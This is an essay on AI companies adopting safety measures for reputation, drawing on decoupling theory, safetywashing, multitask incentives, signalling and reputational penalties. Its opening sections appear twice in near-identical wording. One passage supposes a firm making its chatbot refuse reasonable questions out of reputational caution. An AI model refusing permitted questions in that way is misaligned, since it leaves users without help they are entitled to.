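# When AI safety measures are adopted for reputation rather than risk reduction

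## What does it mean to adopt a safety measure for reputation?

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Customers, employees, investors and governments watch how these companies guard against the harm their models might do, but some precautions are far easier to see than others. OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, which describes the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can download it, compare it with the previous version and complain about the changes. A company like this also has to decide which employees, and which of its own AI agents, can access the files that hold a trained model, and somebody has to read the access logs. If nobody reads them, no customer or journalist will know, at least until something goes wrong.

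Reputational adoption means taking up a safety measure mainly for how it looks to outsiders. The term describes the motive, not whether the measure works. Suppose a company hires outside testers because a rival did so and a large customer asked about it. The testers may still find a serious flaw, and the company may fix it. Another company may sincerely believe in a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, spend heavily on it, and learn that users can get around it in an afternoon. People often mistakenly infer from a company's motive whether its safety measure works.

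Motives are also mixed and hard to observe. The head of security wants to stop thieves, the sales team wants a certificate to show to banks, the chief executive wants something to tell legislators, and all of them approve the same budget. Even a plain failure to follow a policy reveals little about intent. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that firms under identical pressure departed from their own policies in different ways and for different reasons. When the response developed locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Interviews are a weak way to detect deliberate deception, since the people responsible have an incentive to call it a muddle, but it is believable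 that large organisations produce such gaps unintentionally.

Three questions help assess a safety measure: does the company carry it out, does doing so reduce risk, and would the company keep it if nobody could see it? An inspector with access can answer the first. The second requires evidence about results, which is much scarcer. The third comes closest to motive. Nobody can answer it directly because it is hypothetical, but there is indirect evidence in what companies spend on safeguards that earn no public credit, and in what they do with a pledge once keeping it becomes burdensome (some AI companies have weakened theirs). A measure that a company would drop if nobody could see it can still be worth having, as long as somebody keeps watching.

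### Policies as ceremony

The idea that an organisation might keep a policy without following it comes from sociology. Researchers kept finding that daily work in modern organisations was only loosely related to their departments, programmes and written procedures. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why organisations had so many of these formal structures. The standard explanation was that the structures coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan proposed that laws, professions and public opinion also create shared beliefs about what a proper organisation has, and that organisations adopt structures to match. They called these beliefs "myths" because people assume the structures are useful without checking. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, which brings funding, credit and some protection from blame.

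In one of their examples, which concerns safety, an employer needs No Smoking rules and signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. In another, economic forecasts can help managers win over investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and after a failure the managers can point to the forecasts as proof of prudence.

Ceremonial rules then conflict with practical work, because the rules are general while the work is particular, and because different audiences want incompatible things. An organisation that inspected itself closely would mostly record its own failures to conform. So managers delegate to professionals and leave them alone, keep goals vague, and measure activity instead of results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. This lasting gap between what an organisation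 says it does and what it does or achieves is called decoupling. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies help maintain it, often accepting credentials at face value because that makes for a steadier relationship than inspection would.

How much organizations adopt safety measures for reputation depends on how easily outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and condemn it. It is much harder to show that a school has taught a graduate badly, so schools survive because people trust their procedures. AI safety seems to me more like schooling than like cars, because a model that has not yet caused a disaster looks much the same whether it is safe or its maker has been lucky.

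## What does it mean to adopt a safety measure for reputation?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Customers, employees, investors and governments watch how these companies guard against the harm their models might do, but some precautions are much easier to see than others. OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, which describes the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can download it, compare it with the previous version and criticize the changes. These companies also have to decide which employees, and which of their own AI agents, can access the files that hold a trained model, and someone has to read the access logs. If nobody reads them, customers and journalists won't know, at least until something goes wrong.

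Reputational adoption means taking up a safety measure mainly for how it looks to outsiders. The term describes a motive and leaves open whether the measure works. A company might hire outside testers because a rival did so and a large customer asked about it, and the testers might still find a serious flaw that the company then fixes. Another company might sincerely believe in a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, spend heavily on it, and learn that users can get round it in an afternoon. People often infer from a company's motive whether its measure works, but the motive isn't enough to show that.

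Motives are also mixed and hard to observe. The head of security wants to stop thieves, the sales team wants a certificate to show to banks, the chief executive wants something to tell legislators, and all of them approve the same budget. Even when a firm plainly fails to follow its own policy, it is hard to infer intent. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure departed from their own policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where the response developed locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Interviews are a weak way to detect deliberate deception, since the people responsible have every reason to call it a muddle, but real muddle is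 also plausible in a large organisation.

It is useful to ask whether the company carries the measure out, whether the measure reduces risk, and whether the company would keep it if nobody could see it. An inspector with access can often determine whether a company does what it promised. It is harder to determine whether the measure reduces risk, because evidence about results is scarce. Nobody can directly observe what a company would do unwatched, but there is indirect evidence in how much it spends on safeguards that earn no public credit and in what it does with a pledge once keeping it becomes expensive. Some AI companies have weakened their pledges. A measure that a company would drop if nobody could see it can still be worth having, but it depends on somebody continuing to watch.

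### Policies as ceremony

Sociologists have long recognised that an organisation might keep a policy without following it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) wanted to explain why modern organisations have so many departments, programmes and written procedures when researchers kept finding that daily work was only loosely related to them. They proposed that organisations adopt these structures to match what lawmakers, professions and the public believe a proper organisation has, whereas the standard explanation was that formal structure coordinates work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs "myths" because people assume the structures are useful without checking. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, which brings funding, credit and some protection from blame.

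One of their own examples is about safety. An employer needs No Smoking rules and signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. In another, economic forecasts can help managers win over investors even if nobody reads or believes the forecasts, and after a failure the managers can cite them as proof of prudence.

Ceremony and work then conflict, because the rules are general, the work is specific, and different audiences want incompatible things. An organisation that inspected itself closely would mostly record its own failures to conform. So managers delegate to professionals and leave them alone, keep goals vague, and measure activity instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. This lasting gap between what an organisation says it does and what it does or achieves is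 called decoupling. Outsiders help maintain it. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies often accept credentials at face value, because doing so keeps their relationship with the organisation steadier than inspection would.

Organizations rely more on measures adopted for reputation when outsiders can't easily judge their product. Customers and governments can inspect a car and condemn it, but they can less easily discredit a high school graduate, so schools depend on confidence in their procedures. AI safety is more like schooling than car manufacturing, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a model that has not yet caused a disaster is safe or its maker has been lucky.

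Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with illustrations and closed with hypotheses for others to test. They declined to say whether decoupled organisations serve society badly. They thought the displays of confidence were not fraudulent, because people who commit to the façade often also commit to making things work behind it.

Lauren Edelman's 1992 article, which Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises, examines how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act. The Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define "discrimination". Edelman identified three features of a law that leave organisations to work out what compliance means: ambiguous wording, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. Employers created new offices and positions, and they copied one another's solutions when those had survived a legal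 challenge or never faced one. This is called symbolic compliance, which means meeting a rule or norm through visible structures, such as offices, policies and training, with little change in conduct.

In a 1999 study, Edelman and two co-authors examined internal grievance procedures. Employers had come to believe that having such a procedure would protect them from liability, even if it did little to reduce discrimination. Some courts then began to treat having a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, which made the belief partly true, though other courts still held employers liable. Edelman's *Working law* describes the same process at length, showing how managers decide what a vague law means in daily practice and how their largely symbolic answers then influence lawyers and judges. A statute that only told AI companies to take "reasonable" precautions would similarly leave them to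 decide what that meant in practice.

### Two kinds of gap

The older research mostly pictured decoupling as a policy that stays on paper. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this picture hides a more common and more consequential kind. They distinguish two:

- **Policy-practice decoupling**: the policy exists on paper but nobody carries it out. The No Smoking sign in a room full of smokers is the everyday case.
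- **Means-ends decoupling**: people carry the policy out faithfully but it does not achieve its stated purpose. Imagine an office where everyone sorts waste paper into the correct bin, and a contractor tips the contents of every bin into the same landfill.

An AI company might promise to test each new model and then fail to carry out the promise by skipping a test. It might also run every test it promised and still miss the danger, because the tests cannot detect it.

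Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling to spread because outsiders now demand accountability and transparency, which makes it harder for an organisation to adopt a policy without carrying it out. The organisation does what the policy requires, but the gap is now between that work and what it is meant to achieve. When it is unclear whether the work serves its purpose, the effort to monitor and evaluate it complicates internal structures, leads to endless reform, and diverts resources from core goals. Inspections that check whether staff completed each step will reveal that a policy was neglected, but not that it is useless. They may even make matters worse if staff spend their time documenting steps that protect no one.

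Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both kinds of decoupling in a random sample of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay area. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first one, often because a funder required it. Some leaders lacked the will or the skill to use the plan. Others made planning a routine that had little to do with the charity's purpose. The charities had adopted the same practice under similar pressures, and an outsider who counted the plans would have learned very little about how they were used.

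That study measures the second gap against the organisation's main goals, which is a slightly different test from the landfill example. A recycling scheme can succeed as recycling and still contribute nothing to a bank's business. Research on corporate social responsibility has moved towards judging a measure by its own purpose. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for asking how companies' programmes affect the environment and society, rather than whether companies implement them. This is the test that matters for AI safety, because the public has a large stake in whether a safeguard prevents harm and little stake in whether it serves the company's strategy.

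### "Safetywashing" and its relatives

People who work on AI use the word "safetywashing" for presenting work or products as making AI safer when they do not, or do so much less than claimed. Scholl (2022) proposed the term in *Safetywashing*, posted on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use. One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018, so Scholl probably reinvented the word.

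Scholl, who coined or recoined "safetywashing", modeled the term on "greenwashing", the name environmentalists give to misleading claims of environmental virtue. His example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that the oil company Chevron owns. Chevron reportedly spent little on the preserve and millions on television advertisements about it, though Scholl warned that these figures come from a book hostile to the company. He also mentioned the hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels, which save the hotel laundry costs. He guessed that the signs have a mildly positive net effect on the environment, so he did not think that a self-serving gesture must be empty.

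Scholl worried that as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to make their projects look like contributions to it. He described a start-up that planned to train a model to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and that called this the safest path to general intelligence. Scholl thought the project was more likely to do harm, though he admitted that he knew the company only from its website.

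The discussion under Scholl's post turned immediately to remedies. The researcher Dan Hendrycks pointed to a questionnaire he had helped to introduce, which requires researchers to explain how their paper reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. A sceptic compared it to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and predicted that people with nothing to say about safety would learn to say something anyway. A defender answered that researchers were already making such claims to funders in conversation, and that writing them down at least gives critics something definite to challenge. Both were probably right. *Safetywashing*, a later paper by Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024), examines whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety.

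In 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *beware safety washing*, applied the charge more directly to companies. It lists ways to overstate a commitment to safety, such as choosing the most convenient version of the problem, or showing off a safety team to journalists while giving it little power. It also explains that safety washing does damage because a company that can win approval with the safety label has less reason to do the safety work.

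One reply to *beware safety washing* raised a problem with the comparison to greenwashing. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed measure of whether a company is doing AI safety correctly. This objection has force against accusations of the means-ends kind. For example, the post counts it as a trick to say "safety" and mean freedom from bias, but a reader who thinks bias is a safety problem would see no trick. The objection is much weaker when a company has promised something specific, such as running a particular test, because people can check whether it kept the promise without a theory of AI safety.

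Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, use the related term "ethics washing" for cases where ethics helps a company's reputation but does not bind the company. They counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. In 2024 "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times; only 16 of the articles used any form of the word "ethics". Because OpenAI talks much more about safety than ethics, its critics would be more likely to accuse it of "safetywashing". The counts are not evidence that the accusation is true, since a company that took safety very seriously would also use the word a lot.

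"AI washing" means exaggerating how much a product relies on AI, as when a firm sells "AI-powered" bookkeeping that clerks do by hand. Despite the name, it differs from adopting safety measures for reputation, because it misleads buyers and investors about the technology in a product rather than about whether a powerful model is safe.

### The measures, and who can observe them

Outsiders can see only part of most safety measures that an AI company might adopt.

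| Measure | What it involves | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and for acting on the results | Anyone can read the rules; mainly staff know whether the company follows them |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Trials of whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | The public sees the results the company reports; outside testers can check some of them if they have access |
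| System card | A report, published with a model, on its abilities, tests and safeguards | Anyone can read it; outsiders can rarely tell what the company left out |
| Safety team | Staff who study and reduce the risks of the company's models | Outsiders see announcements, research papers and resignations; insiders see the budget and whether the team can stop a release |
| Security | Protection of models and company systems against theft and sabotage | Security staff and hired testers; others may learn of a weakness only after a breach |
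| Monitoring of internal use | Checks on what models do inside the company, often before public release | Staff, and any outside evaluator the company admits |
| Outside audit | A review of the company's safeguards by an independent body | The auditor sees what the company opens to it; the public sees what the auditor may publish |

A government can let more people see any of these measures by requiring disclosure or sending in its own inspectors. Otherwise, the company largely decides who sees what. The table ranges from the framework, which anyone can quote back at the company, to the access logs, which only the company's staff can read.

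## Why would reputation favour safeguards that can be seen?

Suppose an AI company splits a safety budget of $100 million a year between tests whose results it publishes and a security team that guards the files holding its models and reads the access logs. As an invented example, suppose each safeguard gives protection equal to the square root of the millions spent on it, so that quadrupling the money doubles the protection. A company that values both equally will spend $50 million on each and get 14.1 units of protection in total. Now suppose customers and officials reward the tests, so that a unit of protection from testing is worth twice as much to the company as a unit from security. The company then does best to spend $80 million on tests and $20 million on security. Total protection falls to 13.4 units, so the public gets 5% less safety for the same money, even though both safeguards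 are real and the company has not lied.

That loss assumes a fixed budget. If public attention also leads the company to spend more, then at the same 80:20 split any budget above about $111 million protects people better than the original budget did. But the loss is larger when the safeguards depend on each other, since careful testing achieves little if a thief can copy the model and remove its restrictions. If protection is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together, the same shift reduces protection by a fifth, and the company needs $125 million to restore it.

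The reasoning comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties when it can measure only some of them. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and clear writing, and preferred a flat salary.

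Holmstrom and Milgrom showed when the opponents are right. In their most extreme case, the worker does not mind how the hours are divided between tasks, and the job is worthless unless some of them go to the task that nobody can measure. Any bonus on the measured task then draws all the worker's attention to it, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. The fixed wage works only under the model's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus.

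More generally, the best bonus on the measured task depends on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller, sometimes below zero. C₁₂ is negative if work on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should then pay a larger bonus. Rewarding visible safety work can therefore make sense under this theory when that work also helps with less visible safety work. For example, good logging tools that a company builds to publish test results may also be useful to its security team.

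An employer who sees the problem can also reduce the bonus. Nobody can do that with reputation, because the reward comes from thousands of customers, journalists and officials who each respond to what they happen to see.

Nursing homes provide a fairly direct test. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that after the US government began publishing report cards on nursing home quality, scores improved on the aspects of care that the cards covered and got worse on those they left out. Lu found no evidence that the homes had put less into care, so they seem to have moved effort from the unreported aspects to the reported ones, as in the example of the two safeguards.

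Visibility can also vary over time. Inspectors visit American nursing homes about once a year, and Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll records to track staffing around these visits. On the peak day, nurses worked 10.2 more hours per home than usual and nurse assistants 6.6 more. Staffing returned to normal, or slightly below, the day after the inspection ended. The homes' ratings were still informative, even though homes increased staffing for the inspectors. Chen and Dillender used patients' distance from highly rated homes to account for the possibility that sicker people choose different ones. They estimated that a stay in a highly rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, about 5% of the average risk.

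The oil company BP had a similar pair of safeguards at its refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in March 2005. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents happen often enough to produce a regular injury rate, while corroded pipes and faulty gauges may injure no one for years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that managers had tried to improve safety from 2002 onwards but had concentrated on the frequent accidents while the plant kept deteriorating. An independent panel reached a similar view of BP's American refineries. Its report, as summarised by the Department of Energy (2007), found that relying on injury rates gave BP false confidence that it was controlling the larger risks. Reputation was not obviously the main cause, since BP had ordered deep budget cuts and its executives were themselves relying on the injury figures. But the case shows that a company can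 be misled by its own visible measure, which is worse than misleading only outsiders.

### How much of the harm comes back to the company?

Public attention before an accident rewards visible precautions. The fear of losing business after an accident works differently, because it can give a company reason to pay for precautions that nobody sees. How strong that reason is depends on how much of the harm would come back to the company. The coverage ratio measures this. It is the reputational loss a firm expects from causing a harm, divided by the size of that harm to others:

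coverage ratio = d × a × min(L, V) / H

- **d** is the chance that people notice the harm while the managers responsible still care about the consequences.
- **a** is the chance that they trace it to the firm.
- **L** is the business the firm loses if they do.
- **V** is the whole value of the firm. The term min(L, V) means whichever of L and V is smaller.
- **H** is the harm to other people, in money.

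At a ratio of 1, the firm expects to lose as much as it makes others lose. Below 1, reputation alone gives the firm too little reason to be careful. The ratio does not depend on the probability of an accident, because that probability changes the firm's expected loss and everyone else's in the same proportion.

Here are three cases with invented numbers.

| Case | d | a | Loss to the firm, min(L, V) | Harm to others, H | Coverage ratio |
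|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a user | 0.8 | 0.9 | $50 million | $10 million | 3.6 |
| A catastrophe | 1 | 0.5 | $500 billion (all the firm is worth) | $5 trillion | 0.05 |
| A slow, diffuse harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | $200 million | $1 billion | 0.002 |

In the chatbot case, the firm expects to lose $36 million over a harm of $10 million. It therefore has reason to be more careful than the harm justifies, perhaps by making the chatbot refuse reasonable questions. But it expects to lose only $2 million over a slow harm, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on the product. It would therefore turn down a $5 million remedy that would save other people $1 billion.

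For the catastrophe, a ratio of 0.05 still gives the firm a reason to spend money on prevention, because 5% of an enormous sum is a lot of money. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $50 billion to everyone else and $2.5 billion to the firm. A firm that cared only about its reputation would pay $1 billion for the safeguard, but not $10 billion. If the ratio is low, we should therefore expect firms to spend something on preventing catastrophes, but far too little.

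Better monitoring would help with the slow harm much more than with the catastrophe. If everybody noticed the slow harm and knew who had caused it, its ratio would rise a hundredfold, to 0.2. If the catastrophe were always traced to the firm that caused it, its ratio would only double, to 0.1, because the firm would have nothing more to lose.

Lawyers and economists call this limit the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms who cannot pay for all the damage they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. In Shavell's model, a potential injurer chooses an amount of care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cost the victims ℓ, the socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral injurer who must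 pay for any accident, but whose assets y are smaller than ℓ, minimises x + p(x)y instead. Care therefore rises with wealth, and an injurer with very few assets takes none.

Shavell also pointed out that limited assets distort the decision whether to do something dangerous at all. An electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would never have to pay most of them. For an AI company, the corresponding decision is whether to build a given model, and adding safeguards afterwards can't settle that.

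Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who took proper care owes nothing. Because proper care removes liability entirely, rather than just lowering the chance of having to pay, even an injurer who could not cover the whole loss may take it. The public could create a similarly strong incentive by forgiving careful companies and punishing careless ones, but it would have to be able to tell them apart, which is difficult when safeguards are hidden. Insurers face the same difficulty. In a follow-up, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe it and to weaken the incentive when they cannot.

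The coverage ratio leaves out several reasons a company might prevent harm. Courts can impose damages and fines, which have the same limit because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth, but they can also send managers to prison, a personal threat however little the firm has left. The ratio also counts only losses, while a good reputation can attract customers and recruits before anything goes wrong. Managers may not want to hurt people, and some would spend heavily to prevent a catastrophe even at a coverage ratio of zero. A low ratio therefore describes the incentive from reputation and does not predict everything a company will do.

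The reputational loss from a $5 trillion accident is also hard to estimate, because researchers can measure how much market value firms lose after scandals but have no such record for an accident of that size. The loss of business depends partly on whether the accident harms customers, who can take their money elsewhere, or people who usually have no business with the firm to withdraw.

### When does a safeguard tell outsiders anything?

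A careful company would like outsiders to know that it is careful, even in ways they cannot inspect. It can try to show this with a costly signal, an act that would be too expensive for a careless company. In the classic account, *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones and uses education as a guide. In his example, productive workers are worth 2 and the others 1, so being taken for productive brings a reward of 1. Reaching education level y* costs an unproductive worker y* and a productive worker half as much. If y* is 1.5, productive workers study because it costs them 0.75, less than the reward, while unproductive workers don't because it would cost them 1.5. Education separates the two groups in this way for any y* between 1 and 2.

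A safety measure helps outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones when the reward for adopting it is more than it costs a careful company but less than it costs a careless one. In an invented example, publishing a safety policy costs either kind of AI company 1 and brings a reward of 10 in sales and goodwill. Both publish, so outsiders can't use the policy to tell them apart. An outside audit costs the careful company 3, mostly in staff time, and the careless one 15, because it would have to repair years of neglect to pass. If the audit also brings a reward of 10, the careful company gains 7 by submitting to it and the careless one would lose 5, so only the careful company has a reason to be audited.

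A large enough reward can stop the audit from separating careful companies from careless ones. If large customers begin to insist on the audit and passing becomes worth 20, the careless company gains 5 by paying 15 to pass as well. This may be a good result if the 15 pays for real repairs, because the careless company becomes safer, even though passing no longer shows which company was careful to begin with. But if the careless company finds a lenient auditor who will pass it for 8, it still profits from the certificate, which then neither separates the companies nor protects anyone.

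In Spence's example, students learn nothing useful; education only reveals what they were already like. A costly safety measure can be wasteful in the same way. A careful company might spend heavily to prove that it is careful when the money would do more good if spent on its security team. If a careless rival would find a measure too expensive, adopting it is evidence that a company is careful, but not that the measure reduces risk.

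AI companies also have more opportunity than Spence's job seekers to build a reputation for honesty. He chose people who look for work too rarely to build one. A frontier AI company releases models repeatedly, and outsiders who catch it in a false statement can discount the next one. Even a promise that is easy to make carries some information when the company expects to release another model in a few months and people are likely to find out whether it kept its word.

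### Why can the threat of exposure make companies say less?

Companies can mislead people without saying anything false, by publishing favourable facts and withholding unfavourable ones. This is called selective disclosure. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) give the example of Royal Caribbean, a cruise line that pointed to its advanced wastewater systems as a sign of environmental progress. It had fitted them to 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes a way to measure selective disclosure by checking whether companies report many minor environmental indicators but leave out the important ones. An AI company could disclose selectively by describing ten successful tests at length and omitting an eleventh that failed.

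Lyon and Maxwell modelled what happens when activists punish companies for hiding failures. In the model, a company has two projects, each of which may turn out well or badly. Its managers may or may not know the results when they report. They can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. If they announce only one success, an activist may investigate, and punishes the company if it finds that they concealed a failure. Investors also draw their own conclusions from whatever the company leaves out.

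The managers' choice is hard when they know of one success and one failure. As an invented example, suppose a success adds $100 million to the company's value, a failure adds nothing, and each project has an 80% chance of success. Lyon and Maxwell's equations give the following values, in millions of dollars.

| What the company reports | No threat; managers know half of all results | Expected penalty of $100m; managers know half | Expected penalty of $100m; managers know 95% |
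|---|---|---|---|
| The success only | **167** | 80 | 80 |
| Both results | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| Nothing | 133 | **127** | 33 |

Without any threat, the company announces good results and hides bad ones. The threat stops that, but if managers often don't know their own results, the company does better to report nothing. Investors expect it to do well, so they assume that it is probably silent because it doesn't know. The public then learns of neither good results nor bad ones. If everybody knows that the managers almost certainly have the results, silence looks like an admission of failure, so the company reports them whether they are good or bad.

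The threat pushes companies that outsiders already expect to perform badly in the opposite direction, towards full disclosure, because they gain a lot from announcing a success and lose little by admitting a failure that everybody had assumed. In the model, the companies that go quiet are those with good prospects and poor information about their own results. Lyon and Maxwell mention research on the oil industry that fits what the model predicts for badly regarded firms under pressure. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters.

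The most troubling part of the model for AI safety is that managers have no reason to find out how their projects are doing. Knowing about a failure doesn't help them and makes their silence look worse. A company might therefore avoid running a test if it would then have to publish the result or be suspected of hiding it. Requiring the test would prevent the company from using ignorance as an excuse. Lyon and Maxwell similarly argue for public policies that encourage firms to adopt environmental management systems, which help managers track the damage their firms do.

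The model treats companies' projects as fixed, so it cannot show whether the threat of exposure leads companies to behave better as well as report differently. It also assumes a single audience, while real companies answer to several. Frontier AI companies are growing very fast, and the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* reports that another of Lyon's studies found greenwashing more common among firms that were expanding or that needed a regulator's permission for a new project.

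### What would count against this theory?

If these arguments are right, rising public attention should increase what companies spend on published tests and policies faster than what they spend on security and internal monitoring. If spending on the hidden safeguards kept pace, that would count against the multitask argument, or would suggest that visible and hidden safety work help each other more than they compete. Firms should also lose more, relative to the damage, from sudden harms that people can trace to them than from slow or untraceable ones. The coverage ratio would be a poor guide if markets punished both kinds of harm about equally, or if companies that faced no legal pressure spent as readily on preventing harm to strangers as on preventing harm to customers. That last finding would suggest that managers' own values drive this spending more than fear of a bad reputation does.

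Signalling theory predicts that policies that are easy to adopt will be weak evidence of how a company behaves, and that measures too burdensome for a careless company will be stronger evidence. It would count against the theory if firms that had only signed a pledge were reliably safer than similar firms that had not. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that harsher punishment for selective disclosure will lead some well-regarded companies to disclose nothing, and that this will happen less where outsiders know the company has run the tests.

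Careful and careless companies both have reason to publish safety policies, so counting those policies cannot show whether safeguards were adopted for reputation or to reduce risk. The useful evidence shows what companies do when outsiders aren't watching. Payroll records, for example, showed how nursing homes staffed their wards the day after inspectors left.

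## Which kinds of harm cost a company its reputation?

When news of misconduct breaks, the firm's share price usually falls, partly because investors expect the firm to pay fines, compensation, legal fees and other direct costs. If the price falls further than those costs justify, investors presumably also expect customers to leave, lenders to charge more or suppliers to ask for stricter terms. This extra loss of market value is the reputational penalty. It gives a real figure for the firm's side of the coverage ratio, but not for the harm to everyone else.

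### Measuring the penalty

Economists estimate the penalty with an event study, which compares how a firm's share price moved when the news broke with how it would probably have moved without the news.

1. Find the day on which investors first learned of the misconduct.
2. Take about a year of earlier trading and work out how the firm's shares normally move with the market. This gives a line, expected return = α + β × market return, where α is the shares' usual daily drift and β is how strongly they follow the market.
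3. For a few days around the news, subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return. Add it up over those days.
4. Turn the total into money, and subtract the fine, the compensation and any other direct cost.

Suppose a regulator announces that a bank worth £10 billion mis-sold insurance. The bank's β is 1.2 and its α is zero. Over three days the market rises by 1%, so the bank's shares should have risen by 1.2%, but they fall by 2.8%. The abnormal return is −4%, or £400 million. Subtracting the regulator's £30 million fine and the £70 million it ordered in compensation leaves a reputational penalty of £300 million, or 3% of the bank's value.

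It is often hard to choose the day on which to measure the change in share price. In the United States, news of a case can come out over several years, as rumours, an investigation, charges, a fine and then lawsuits from investors. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) avoided much of this problem in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* by studying Britain, where financial regulators normally published nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, and investors almost never sued. Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements from 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then dropped cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, the firm had changed hands or other news might have moved the price, which left 40. The table gives averages as a share of the firm's market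 value.

| | Firm harmed its customers or investors (26 cases) | Firm harmed other people (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | none |
| Change left after direct costs | **−2.31%** | **+0.43%** |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines. It came from cases where the firm had wronged people it did business with, for example by mis-selling products or delaying news that its investors needed. The other firms had manipulated share prices, failed to guard against money laundering or failed to report trades in other companies' shares. They paid somewhat larger fines, but their shares did not fall. The small rise in the right-hand column could easily be chance.

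Armour and colleagues also tested whether investors were instead reacting to the profit a firm would lose by giving up the misconduct. They compared misconduct that had clearly made money, such as mis-selling, with misconduct that had not, such as poor protection of customers' data. They found no significant difference in reputational loss, although 25 cases are too few to rule out a modest one. The size of the fine did not predict the reputational loss either, so a regulator probably can't increase that loss just by imposing a larger fine.

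### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The British cases divide into counterparty harm, which falls on people who deal with the firm, such as customers, investors and staff, and third-party harm, which falls on everyone else. A customer who hears that a bank cheated other customers has a selfish reason to leave. If the bank instead let a stranger launder money, the customer may disapprove but can expect the same service as before.

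False accounts are a clear case of counterparty harm, because investors rely on them. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 firms that American authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. These firms lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated, and about 9% reflected expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, worth roughly 25% of the firm's value and over 7.5 times the legal penalties.

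Pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that broke environmental rules between 1980 and 2000. The companies lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them, and larger penalties went with larger losses. Damage to their reputations therefore added little to the loss.

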